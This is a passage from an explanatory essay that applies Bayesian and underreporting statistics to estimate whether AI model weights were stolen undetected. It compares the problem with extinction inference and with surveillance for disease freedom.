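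The developer's obvious next step is to test whether the alarm was working throughout. If it was, the probability of a theft falls to 2.4%. If it was broken, the probability goes back to 20%.

### How much depends on the states

States account for most of the hidden thefts, so the result depends mostly on how likely a state was to steal the weights and how visible such a theft would be. The table varies only these two inputs and shows the total probability that the developer's weights were stolen, given no evidence of theft.

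| Starting probability of a theft by a state | Visibility 0.0975 | Visibility 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 54% | 27% |

An observer might believe that states have hardly tried to steal the weights, that the developer would notice half of their thefts, and that outsiders would expose half of the rest. Those beliefs correspond to the 2% row with a visibility of 0.75, which gives a total of 3.3%. Another observer might think there was an even chance that a state had stolen the weights and keep the example's low visibility, which gives a total of 54%.

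The developer's silence is hardly any evidence for one observer's view over the other's, because both thought silence was about equally likely. The first gave it a probability of 91%, and the second gave it 88%.

The starting probability causes most of the gap. If the first observer accepts the lower visibility, the total rises only from 3.3% to 4.7%. If that observer also accepts the 50% starting probability, the total rises to 54%. The second observer's odds of a hidden theft by a state against no theft are about 200 times the first's. The difference in starting probability contributes a factor of 55, and the difference in visibility a factor of 3.6.

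Visibility matters more when the starting probability is higher. At a starting probability of 50%, raising visibility from 0.0975 to 0.75 halves the total. But a visibility of 0.75 is hard to defend, given how long state intruders have stayed hidden elsewhere.

### Evidence that could narrow the range

The starting probability for states depends on whether a state made a serious attempt and whether the attempt would work, so better evidence would have to concern these two factors. Ro Khanna's letters to the AI companies bear on both. Alper reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt to reach the weights and asked what security measures the companies use against this kind of theft.

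A company might answer that it had caught and stopped a serious attempt by a state. In the example, this would raise the chance of an attempt from 0.5 to 1. If the chance that the state eventually succeeded stayed at 0.2, the starting probability for states would double to 20%, and the developer's total after silence would be 22.7%. But stopping the attempt is also evidence that the company's defences work. If that lowered the chance of success to 0.1, the total would stay at 12.6%.

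If the company said it knew of no attempt, that would be much weaker evidence, because a developer that misses most thefts by states probably also misses many of their attempts.

Tests that give the hired team resources closer to a state's would improve the estimate of the second factor, the chance of success. If the results lowered it from 0.2 to 0.1, the total probability of theft given the silence would fall to 7.6%.

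A government may have evidence that no company can collect. Suppose an intelligence agency's own sources would reveal 40% of the state thefts that the developer misses, and the developer tells the agency everything it knows. If the agency has heard nothing, its total probability of theft is 9.0%. It could share that conclusion with the developer without revealing its sources, although the developer would have to trust the agency's 40% estimate.

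### Searching old records

The developer can also pay specialists to search the last three years of its records for a theft by a state. Suppose they have a 50% chance of finding one that everyone has missed so far. In the group of 1,000 developers, such searches would reveal 45 of the 90 hidden thefts by states. If the specialists find nothing at a particular developer, the probability of a theft there falls from 12.6% to 8.1%. If their chance of finding a theft by a state were 10%, the probability would fall only to 11.7%, and if it were 80%, to 5.1%.

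The chance must refer to thefts that routine monitoring has already missed, so success against test intruders is a poor guide to it.

How much a clean result lowers the probability of theft also depends on how many records survive. If the developer keeps its logs for the standard 90 days, and a theft was equally likely on any day of the three years, the logs cover only 8% of thefts. Specialists who find 80% of the thefts that surviving logs cover would find fewer than 7% of all the hidden thefts by states, and a clean result would lower the probability to 12.0%. With a year of logs it would be 10.2%, and with all three years 5.1%. A theft was more likely in the last year than in the first, so a clean result from short logs would lower the probability somewhat more than calculated here. A developer that wants reassurance in 2029 should start keeping its logs now.

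Some evidence lasts longer than the ordinary logs. Old backups helped with Brickstorm, and Yoder and colleagues point to a Windows record of connections between machines that often goes back much further. They found no malware sample or control address that the intruders had used at more than one victim, so they advise searching for the intruders' methods, such as the copying of sensitive servers. A search that only compares files with a list of known malware could miss the intruders.

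At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of their tool after the investigation had started, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. They were evidently watching the investigators. A weight thief could do the same only if they had stayed in the network, for example to steal the next model.

Searches do find intruders. The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expected many organisations that looked for the BRICKSTORM intruders to find them. Google sells security services, though, so it has an interest in recommending searches.

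In the example, a search that would find half of all thefts by states has a 4.9% chance of finding one, since most silent developers have lost nothing. Whether the search is worth paying for depends on what the developer would do with the discovery. For animal diseases, Meletis and colleagues describe how to make this decision by weighing the cost of looking against the expected cost of wrongly declaring a region free of disease. If learning of the theft would save the developer $100 million, perhaps because it could warn the government and fix the weakness before its next model, the search is worth about $4.9 million. A government might value the discovery far more than the company does, which would be a reason to fund part of the search publicly.

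### Reporting the estimate

Meletis and colleagues write that anyone who wants to show a region is free of a disease must first define what counts as a case, which animals and period the claim covers, and how common the disease is assumed to be if present. Otherwise two people who agree on the evidence can report different numbers because they are estimating different things.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but according to the French version of Alper's Reuters article, only a few cases are known. Without a definition of a "case", a reader can't tell whether the two statements conflict or whether the second includes unconfirmed thefts or thefts from smaller companies.

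The estimate should also appear alongside its inputs, its date and the observer whose evidence it uses. Meletis and colleagues explain that when nobody has found a disease, the test results can't show whether the assumptions about the disease were right, so the answer depends on those assumptions. Likewise, when nobody has found a theft, the estimate depends on the assumptions about theft.

A report of the worked example for the public could read as follows:

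As of 15 November 2026, an observer relying on public information should put the probability that someone has stolen a usable copy of this developer's weights in the past three years at about 14%. This assumes that the probability was 20% before considering the lack of public evidence, that states account for half of that 20%, and that a theft by a state would have a 7% chance of being publicly known by now. Other assumptions about states give results from 5% to 56%.

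The range in this report is slightly higher than the developer's 3.3% to 54% because the public sees less than the developer does. It comes from changing the two inputs about states and leaving the others fixed. Changing the inputs for insiders as well would widen it. It is not a confidence interval calculated from data, and nobody has shown that the truth is 95% likely to lie inside it. Welsh similarly criticizes calculations like the one for Flight 447 for accounting only for the uncertainties that the analysts chose to include.

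Combining the estimates into one number can hide how much they disagree. A developer that finds the 3.3% and 54% sets of assumptions equally believable should put the probability of a theft at 28%, which neither set supports. Stone and colleagues published two maps because they doubted the beacons, one using the 77% estimate and the other assuming that neither beacon had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability area on the second map. A developer could likewise publish one result that assumes its central log system was secure and another that assumes an intruder controlled it.

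Littlewood and Strigini defend using rough probabilities for security, even though nobody can use statistics to forecast one-off attacks by hostile governments. The calculation lets other people question each assumption, and some conclusions hold over a wide range of inputs. In the example, states account for a larger share of hidden thefts than of all thefts whenever the developer's visibility for state thefts is below 0.75, the average for the other two kinds of thief. That conclusion is much safer than the 12.6% figure. The decimal place is useful for checking the arithmetic but should not appear in a public statement.

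## How the estimate changes with time and with the number of developers

The worked example estimates the probability of a theft at one developer on one date, and it treats a theft from last week as if it were as likely to have come to light as one from three years ago. But thefts take time to come to light, thieves can steal weights more than once, and several companies hold weights worth stealing. These facts affect how much an observer can learn from the absence of evidence.

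### Recent thefts are the least visible

Suppose a thief took a developer's weights at some point in the past three years, with every moment equally likely. Suppose also that half of such thefts eventually come to light, after an average delay of one year. (The theft rates, visibilities and delays in this section are invented, though one year is close to the 393 days that the Brickstorm intruders stayed hidden on average.)

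If a theft that will eventually come to light has the same chance of doing so every day, the delay follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The chance that such a theft has come to light within t years is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, where e is about 2.718. Only half of thefts ever come to light, so:

visibility after t years = 0.5 × (1 − e⁻ᵗ)

This gives 4% for a theft one month ago, 32% for one a year ago and 48% for one three years ago. The average over the whole three years is:

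v = 0.5 × [1 − (1 − e⁻³)/3] = 0.34

The visibility today is therefore 34%. If the starting probability of a theft is 20%, silence lowers it to 14.1%. An observer who forgets about the delay and uses a visibility of 50% would get 11.1%.

| When the theft happened | Visibility today | Share of hidden thefts |
|---|---|---|
| In the past 12 months | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| One to two years ago | 38.4% | 31.2% |
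| Two to three years ago | 45.7% | 27.5% |

Silence lowers the probability of a theft in the past year only from 6.7% to 5.8%. If thefts have become more common, the average visibility, v, is lower still. If the chances of a theft in the three years are in the ratio 10 to 15 to 35, like the invented chances of an attempt by a state, v falls to 28%.

The length of the delay matters about as much. An average delay of two months would give a visibility of 47%, and three years would give 18%. The public learns of a theft later than the developer does, because the developer takes time to announce it. F5 announced the theft of its data 67 days after discovering it. If AI developers took as long, the lack of an announcement would be almost no evidence about whether weights were stolen in the past two months.

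If another year passes without news of a theft, the probability that one happened in the original three years falls from 14.1% to 12.2%. But thieves would also have had another year to steal weights, and if they kept up the same pace, the probability of a theft at any time in the four years would be 18.5%. A developer could therefore become more confident every year that nobody stole its 2024 model, but less confident that nobody has ever stolen one of its models.

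### Thefts that can happen more than once

The starting probability p allows for at most one theft. Over longer periods, it is easier to use the theft rate λ, the average number of thefts per year. If thefts occur independently and at a steady rate, the number of thefts in T years follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no theft is e^(−λT). At a rate of 0.2, or one theft every five years on average, the chance of at least one theft in three years is 45%.

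Suppose each theft has the same chance v of coming to light. If the expected number of thefts is m = λT, the chance of exactly x found thefts and h hidden ones is the chance of x + h thefts in total, multiplied by the chance that x of them come to light:

[e^(−m) m^(x+h) / (x+h)!] × [(x+h)! / (x! h!)] × vˣ (1−v)ʰ

The (x+h)! terms cancel, and the rest splits into two parts:

[e^(−mv) (mv)ˣ / x!] × [e^(−m(1−v)) (m(1−v))ʰ / h!]

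The left part contains only the number of found thefts and the right part only the number of hidden ones, so the two numbers are independent. If the rate is 0.2 thefts a year and v is 30%, the expected number of hidden thefts in three years is 0.42. The chance of at least one is then 34%, whether the developer has found no thefts or three.

Silence still lowers the chance of a theft of any kind from 45% to 34%, but only because it rules out thefts that became public. An observer who knew the rate of theft for certain would learn nothing about hidden thefts from silence.

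When the rate of theft is unknown, it is reasonable to take one discovered theft as a sign that there were others. The discovery makes high rates more believable, and finding no thefts makes them less believable. Finding none is evidence about hidden thefts only because it is evidence about the rate.

### When nobody knows the rate

An observer who doesn't know the rate of theft can spread probability over the possible rates. A common choice is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, here a shape and a number of years. With a shape of 1 and 5 years, the probability density at each rate λ is proportional to e^(−5λ). Low rates are then more likely than high ones, and the mean is 1/5, or 0.2 thefts a year.

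Averaged over these beliefs, the chance of no theft in T years is 5/(5+T). Over three years it is 5/8, so the chance of at least one theft is 37.5%.

Suppose each theft has a 30% chance of coming to light, and no theft from the developer comes to light in three years. If thefts occur at a rate of λ per year, the chance of this is e^(−0.9λ), because 30% of three years is 0.9. Multiplying by the earlier belief gives a gamma distribution proportional to e^(−5.9λ), with 5.9 years in place of 5. The three years therefore lower the estimate as much as 0.9 years in which every theft would have come to light, and the mean rate falls from 0.20 to 0.17 thefts per year.

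The expected number of hidden thefts is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 times the rate. The chance of none is 5.9/(5.9 + 2.1), or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one theft. Ruling out thefts that would have come to light lowers the chance of at least one theft from 37.5% to 29.6%, and learning that the rate is probably lower brings it down to 26%.

### Several silent developers

Suppose that five developers have each been silent for three years and share the same unknown theft rate. Together they provide 15 developer-years, so before accounting for their silence, the chance that at least one had its weights stolen is 15/20, or 75%.

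The absence of evidence counts as 4.5 years of perfect observation with no thefts, so the probability density of the theft rate λ is now proportional to e^(−9.5λ). The mean rate falls to 0.105, about half its earlier value. The expected number of hidden thefts across the five developers is 10.5λ, so the chance of at least one is 10.5/(9.5 + 10.5), or 52.5%. The chance for any particular developer is 2.1/(9.5 + 2.1), or 18%.

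| Silent developers | Chance of a theft somewhere, before silence | The same, after silence | Chance of a theft at one particular developer, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 75% | 52.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 60% | 13% |
| 20 | 92% | 65% | 8% |

Each additional developer that reports no theft is evidence that thefts are rare, which lowers the estimated chance of theft for every developer in the group. But it is also one more company that might have hidden or missed a theft. The absence of reports can therefore be reassuring about each developer without being reassuring about the whole group. A customer choosing one developer should care about the 18% chance that its weights were stolen, while a government worried that any leading model is in the wrong hands should care about the 52.5% chance of theft from at least one developer.

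The estimated chance that at least one developer has lost its weights is 52.5%. If thefts were independent, an 18% chance for each developer would put it at 63%. The estimate is lower because the developers share the same unknown theft rate, which makes thefts cluster. If the rate is high, several developers have probably lost their weights, and if it is low, probably none has.

The result depends heavily on whether the developers share the same rate of theft. If their rates were unrelated, the absence of evidence of theft at four developers would not change the estimate for the fifth. The estimate for each would stay at 26%, and the chance of at least one theft among the five would be 78%. The truth is presumably between these cases, because the same intelligence services threaten all the leading developers but may prefer the one with the best model.

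Developers may also differ in how often they notice thefts. If thefts become known 60% of the time at two of the five companies and 10% at the other three, the average is still 30% and the chance of a theft at at least one of the five is still 52.5%. But the chance of a theft is 11% at each of the first two companies and 22% at each of the others.

Thefts at different companies may also have a common cause. A thief who broke into a shared supplier might copy the weights of all five developers in one campaign. If each developer then had an independent 30% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one did would be 83%, and its warning could alert the rest, as FireEye's did in the SolarWinds case. If the campaign used a method that none of them could detect, silence from all five would be no better evidence than silence from one.

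### Rare thefts or poor detection

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows what share of thefts becomes public. If both that share, v, and the theft rate, λ, are unknown, an observer who sees no reports can't tell whether thefts are rare or rarely become public. The chance of seeing no reports over T developer-years is e^(−λvT), which depends on the two unknowns only through their product, λv.

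For example, one observer thinks that 0.03 thefts happen per developer-year and that 90% come to light. Another thinks that 0.27 happen and that only 10% come to light. Both therefore expect 0.027 known thefts per developer-year, which gives a 67% chance that none comes to light in 15 developer-years. If none does, neither observer has a reason to adopt the other's estimates, yet the first puts the chance of a hidden theft in that period at 4% and the second at 97%.

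Statisticians who study crimes and diseases that often go unreported have the same difficulty. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) credits Moreno and Girón with describing it in 1998, and notes that some priors meant to express ignorance about both quantities produce an infinite expected number of incidents. These priors give substantial weight to the possibility that almost nobody reports anything, in which case the true number could be almost any size.

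*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that an analyst can always assume that every incident was reported, so that the true rate equals the reported rate. For weight theft, this assumption gives a rate of zero, which nothing in the public record could refute.

Being unsure what share of thefts become known also leads to a different estimate than assuming the average share. Suppose an observer of the five developers thinks it equally likely that 90% or only 10% of thefts become known, and has the same beliefs about the theft rate as before. The chance of 15 developer-years with no known theft is 27% if detection is good and 77% if it is poor. Seeing no known theft therefore raises the probability that detection is poor from 50% to 74%. The chance that at least one developer has had an undetected theft is then 52%, compared with 37.5% if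 the observer assumes that 50% of thefts become known.

More silence can't solve the problem, so the observer needs another kind of evidence. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) describes two options. Researchers can add cases in which they know that reporting was complete, or they can use outside information about the reporting rate. According to the paper, the data alone can't show whether a factor affects the number of incidents or the reporting rate. For instance, big AI companies might announce more thefts than small ones because thieves target them more often, or because their security staff are better at noticing thefts.

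A third option uses repeated reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) studies problems that residents report to a city. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and later reports show how readily people report it. Applying this method to weights would require a theft that somebody had already discovered, so that one could then ask how many others had noticed it independently. No theft has been confirmed at a leading developer, so there is no first report to start from.

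### Extinct species

Biologists face a similar problem when they must judge whether a species is extinct because nobody has seen it for decades. Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach*, credit the statistician Andrew Solow with first applying sighting records to this problem in conservation biology in 1993. His method uses the earlier sightings to judge how surprising the later lack of sightings is.

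Smith and Solow, in *Missing and presumed lost*, apply it to the Caribbean monk seal, which people recorded in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They start the clock at the 1915 sighting, which leaves four sightings in the first 37 of the 96 years to 2011. If the seal still existed and sightings were equally likely at any time, the chance that all four would fall in those first 37 years is:

(37/96)⁴ = 0.022

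The sighting rate doesn't appear in the formula because the calculation treats the number of sightings as fixed and uses only their timing.

Solow also derived a Bayesian version. If there are n sightings, the last at time tₙ in an observation period of length T, the sighting record multiplies the odds that the species survives by (n−1)/[(T/tₙ)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1]. For the seal this factor is 0.18, so someone who thought its survival 50% likely should lower that to 15%. According to *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024), this version assumes a constant sighting rate, no prior opinion about that rate, and an equal chance of extinction at any time.

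Solow's method doesn't work for weight theft. With no sightings, the exponent in (37/96)⁴ becomes zero, so the result is 100% no matter how much time passes. Biologists also know that the species once existed, whereas nobody knows whether there has ever been a theft to detect.

Even with sightings, the result depends on assumptions. If the seal was already dying out, people would have seen it less often each decade, and a long gap would be less surprising. Assuming a steadily declining sighting rate, Smith and Solow get 0.17 instead of 0.022, which is too high to rule out survival by the usual standard. They doubt there was a decline, because the sightings before 1952 show no sign of one. But McCrea and colleagues warn that sighting data alone can't test such assumptions. Similarly, if a thief of model weights got better at hiding, recent thefts would be harder to detect than old ones.

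Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, found the same weakness when they studied foxes in Tasmania. People had found four carcasses there between 2001 and 2006, and none in the years up to 2012. A simple model with constant chances of survival and detection gave estimates that looked precise. When they let the population grow or shrink, and let those chances change with it, the estimates became far less certain and the foxes much more likely to have survived. The number of thieves interested in model weights has probably grown too, so the assumption of a steady theft rate is also doubtful.

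Thorough searches can also fail. Kodikara and colleagues describe the Aldabra banded snail, which a researcher declared extinct in 2007. Nobody had found a recent shell or a live snail since 1997, despite exhaustive targeted surveys in 2005 and 2006. The snail turned up again in 2014.

### Countries without a disease

Vets trying to show that a country is free from a disease are in a position closer to an AI developer's, because the disease may never have been there. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, estimated the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a fox tapeworm that can kill people. Nobody had found the tapeworm in any of them.

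Each year, the method lowers the probability of infection because the tests found nothing, using the formula for silence with f set to zero. It then raises the probability because an infected animal might have arrived since the tests.

Sweden tested 400 foxes in 2003. The researchers assumed that if the parasite was present, 1% of foxes would have it, and their best estimate was that one of the tests they used would detect 84% of infected foxes. Using that test alone, the chance of at least one positive result is:

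1 − (1 − 0.84 × 0.01)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.97

If the parasite initially has a 50% probability of being present, 400 negative tests lower that to 3.3%. The researchers' most likely values for imported dogs imply a 13.5% chance each year that the parasite arrives and spreads, so a year later the probability is 16.4%. Another 400 negative tests lower it to 0.7%. The full calculation, which also used raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and rodents, gave a 99% probability that Sweden was free of the parasite at the end of 2009, and 98% for each of the other two countries.

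These figures depend on the assumed 1%. If the parasite infected only 0.05% of foxes, 400 tests would have about a 15% chance of finding it. Under that assumption, the probability of being free of the parasite fell to 54% for Sweden and 35% for Norway, but stayed at 98% for Finland because experts there had also examined thousands of rodents. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) found the same dependence for polio in Australia. Five years without a case meant a 96.9% probability that the country was free of polio if an outbreak would infect one person in 100,000, but only 56.5% if it would infect one in a million. Similarly, finding no evidence that model weights were stolen is less reassuring if a thief would leave very few traces.

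Sweden found its first infected fox in early 2011, around the time the tapeworm paper appeared. The parasite may have arrived after 2009, or it may have been there all along at a level too low for the surveys to detect, a possibility Wahlström and colleagues had raised.

Years without evidence of theft provide only limited reassurance, because a new theft could happen each year. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of a new theft each year, and an earlier hidden theft has a 10% chance of coming to light each year. If no theft comes to light, the probability of a hidden theft eventually settles at about 18%, because each year's risk of a new theft then offsets the reassurance from another year without evidence. If the yearly chance of discovery were no higher than the yearly chance of a new theft, the probability would keep climbing towards 100%.

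That comparison makes the developer's evidence look stronger than it is. A disease keeps infecting animals, so each year's tests have a new chance of finding it, but a stolen copy on someone else's machines leaves no new traces in the developer's logs.

Vets do share one of the developers' problems. Meletis and colleagues say the chance of a new introduction is almost impossible to estimate from data, because there are too few similar cases. Watkins and colleagues based their estimate on the single imported polio case known in Australia over 30 years, which assumes that health workers had noticed every imported case. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, uses yearly chances of introduction of 1% and 5%. The disease reappeared in Georgia in 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak.

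AI developers lack the tested detection rates that vets have. Vets can go to a country that has the disease, collect infected animals and count how many a test catches. The 84% comes from one such trial of 87 wild foxes, 55 of which had the tapeworm. Detection rates can also show that a large search is nearly useless. Swedish inspectors checked about 88,000 pigs over ten years, but Wahlström and colleagues estimated that the inspectors would notice a tenth of the signs of infection, send a fifth of those to a laboratory, and get a correct diagnosis for 40% of the samples. The inspections had less than a 1% chance each year of revealing the parasite.

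Even these estimates were partly guesses, but they were based on real infections. An AI developer has no set of real weight thefts to test its staff on, and the closest substitute is to hire a team to attempt one. In the fox trial, the test detected 93% of the foxes with more than 21 worms but only 40% of those with 20 or fewer. Similarly, a developer's alarms may detect thefts by criminals but miss those by a state.
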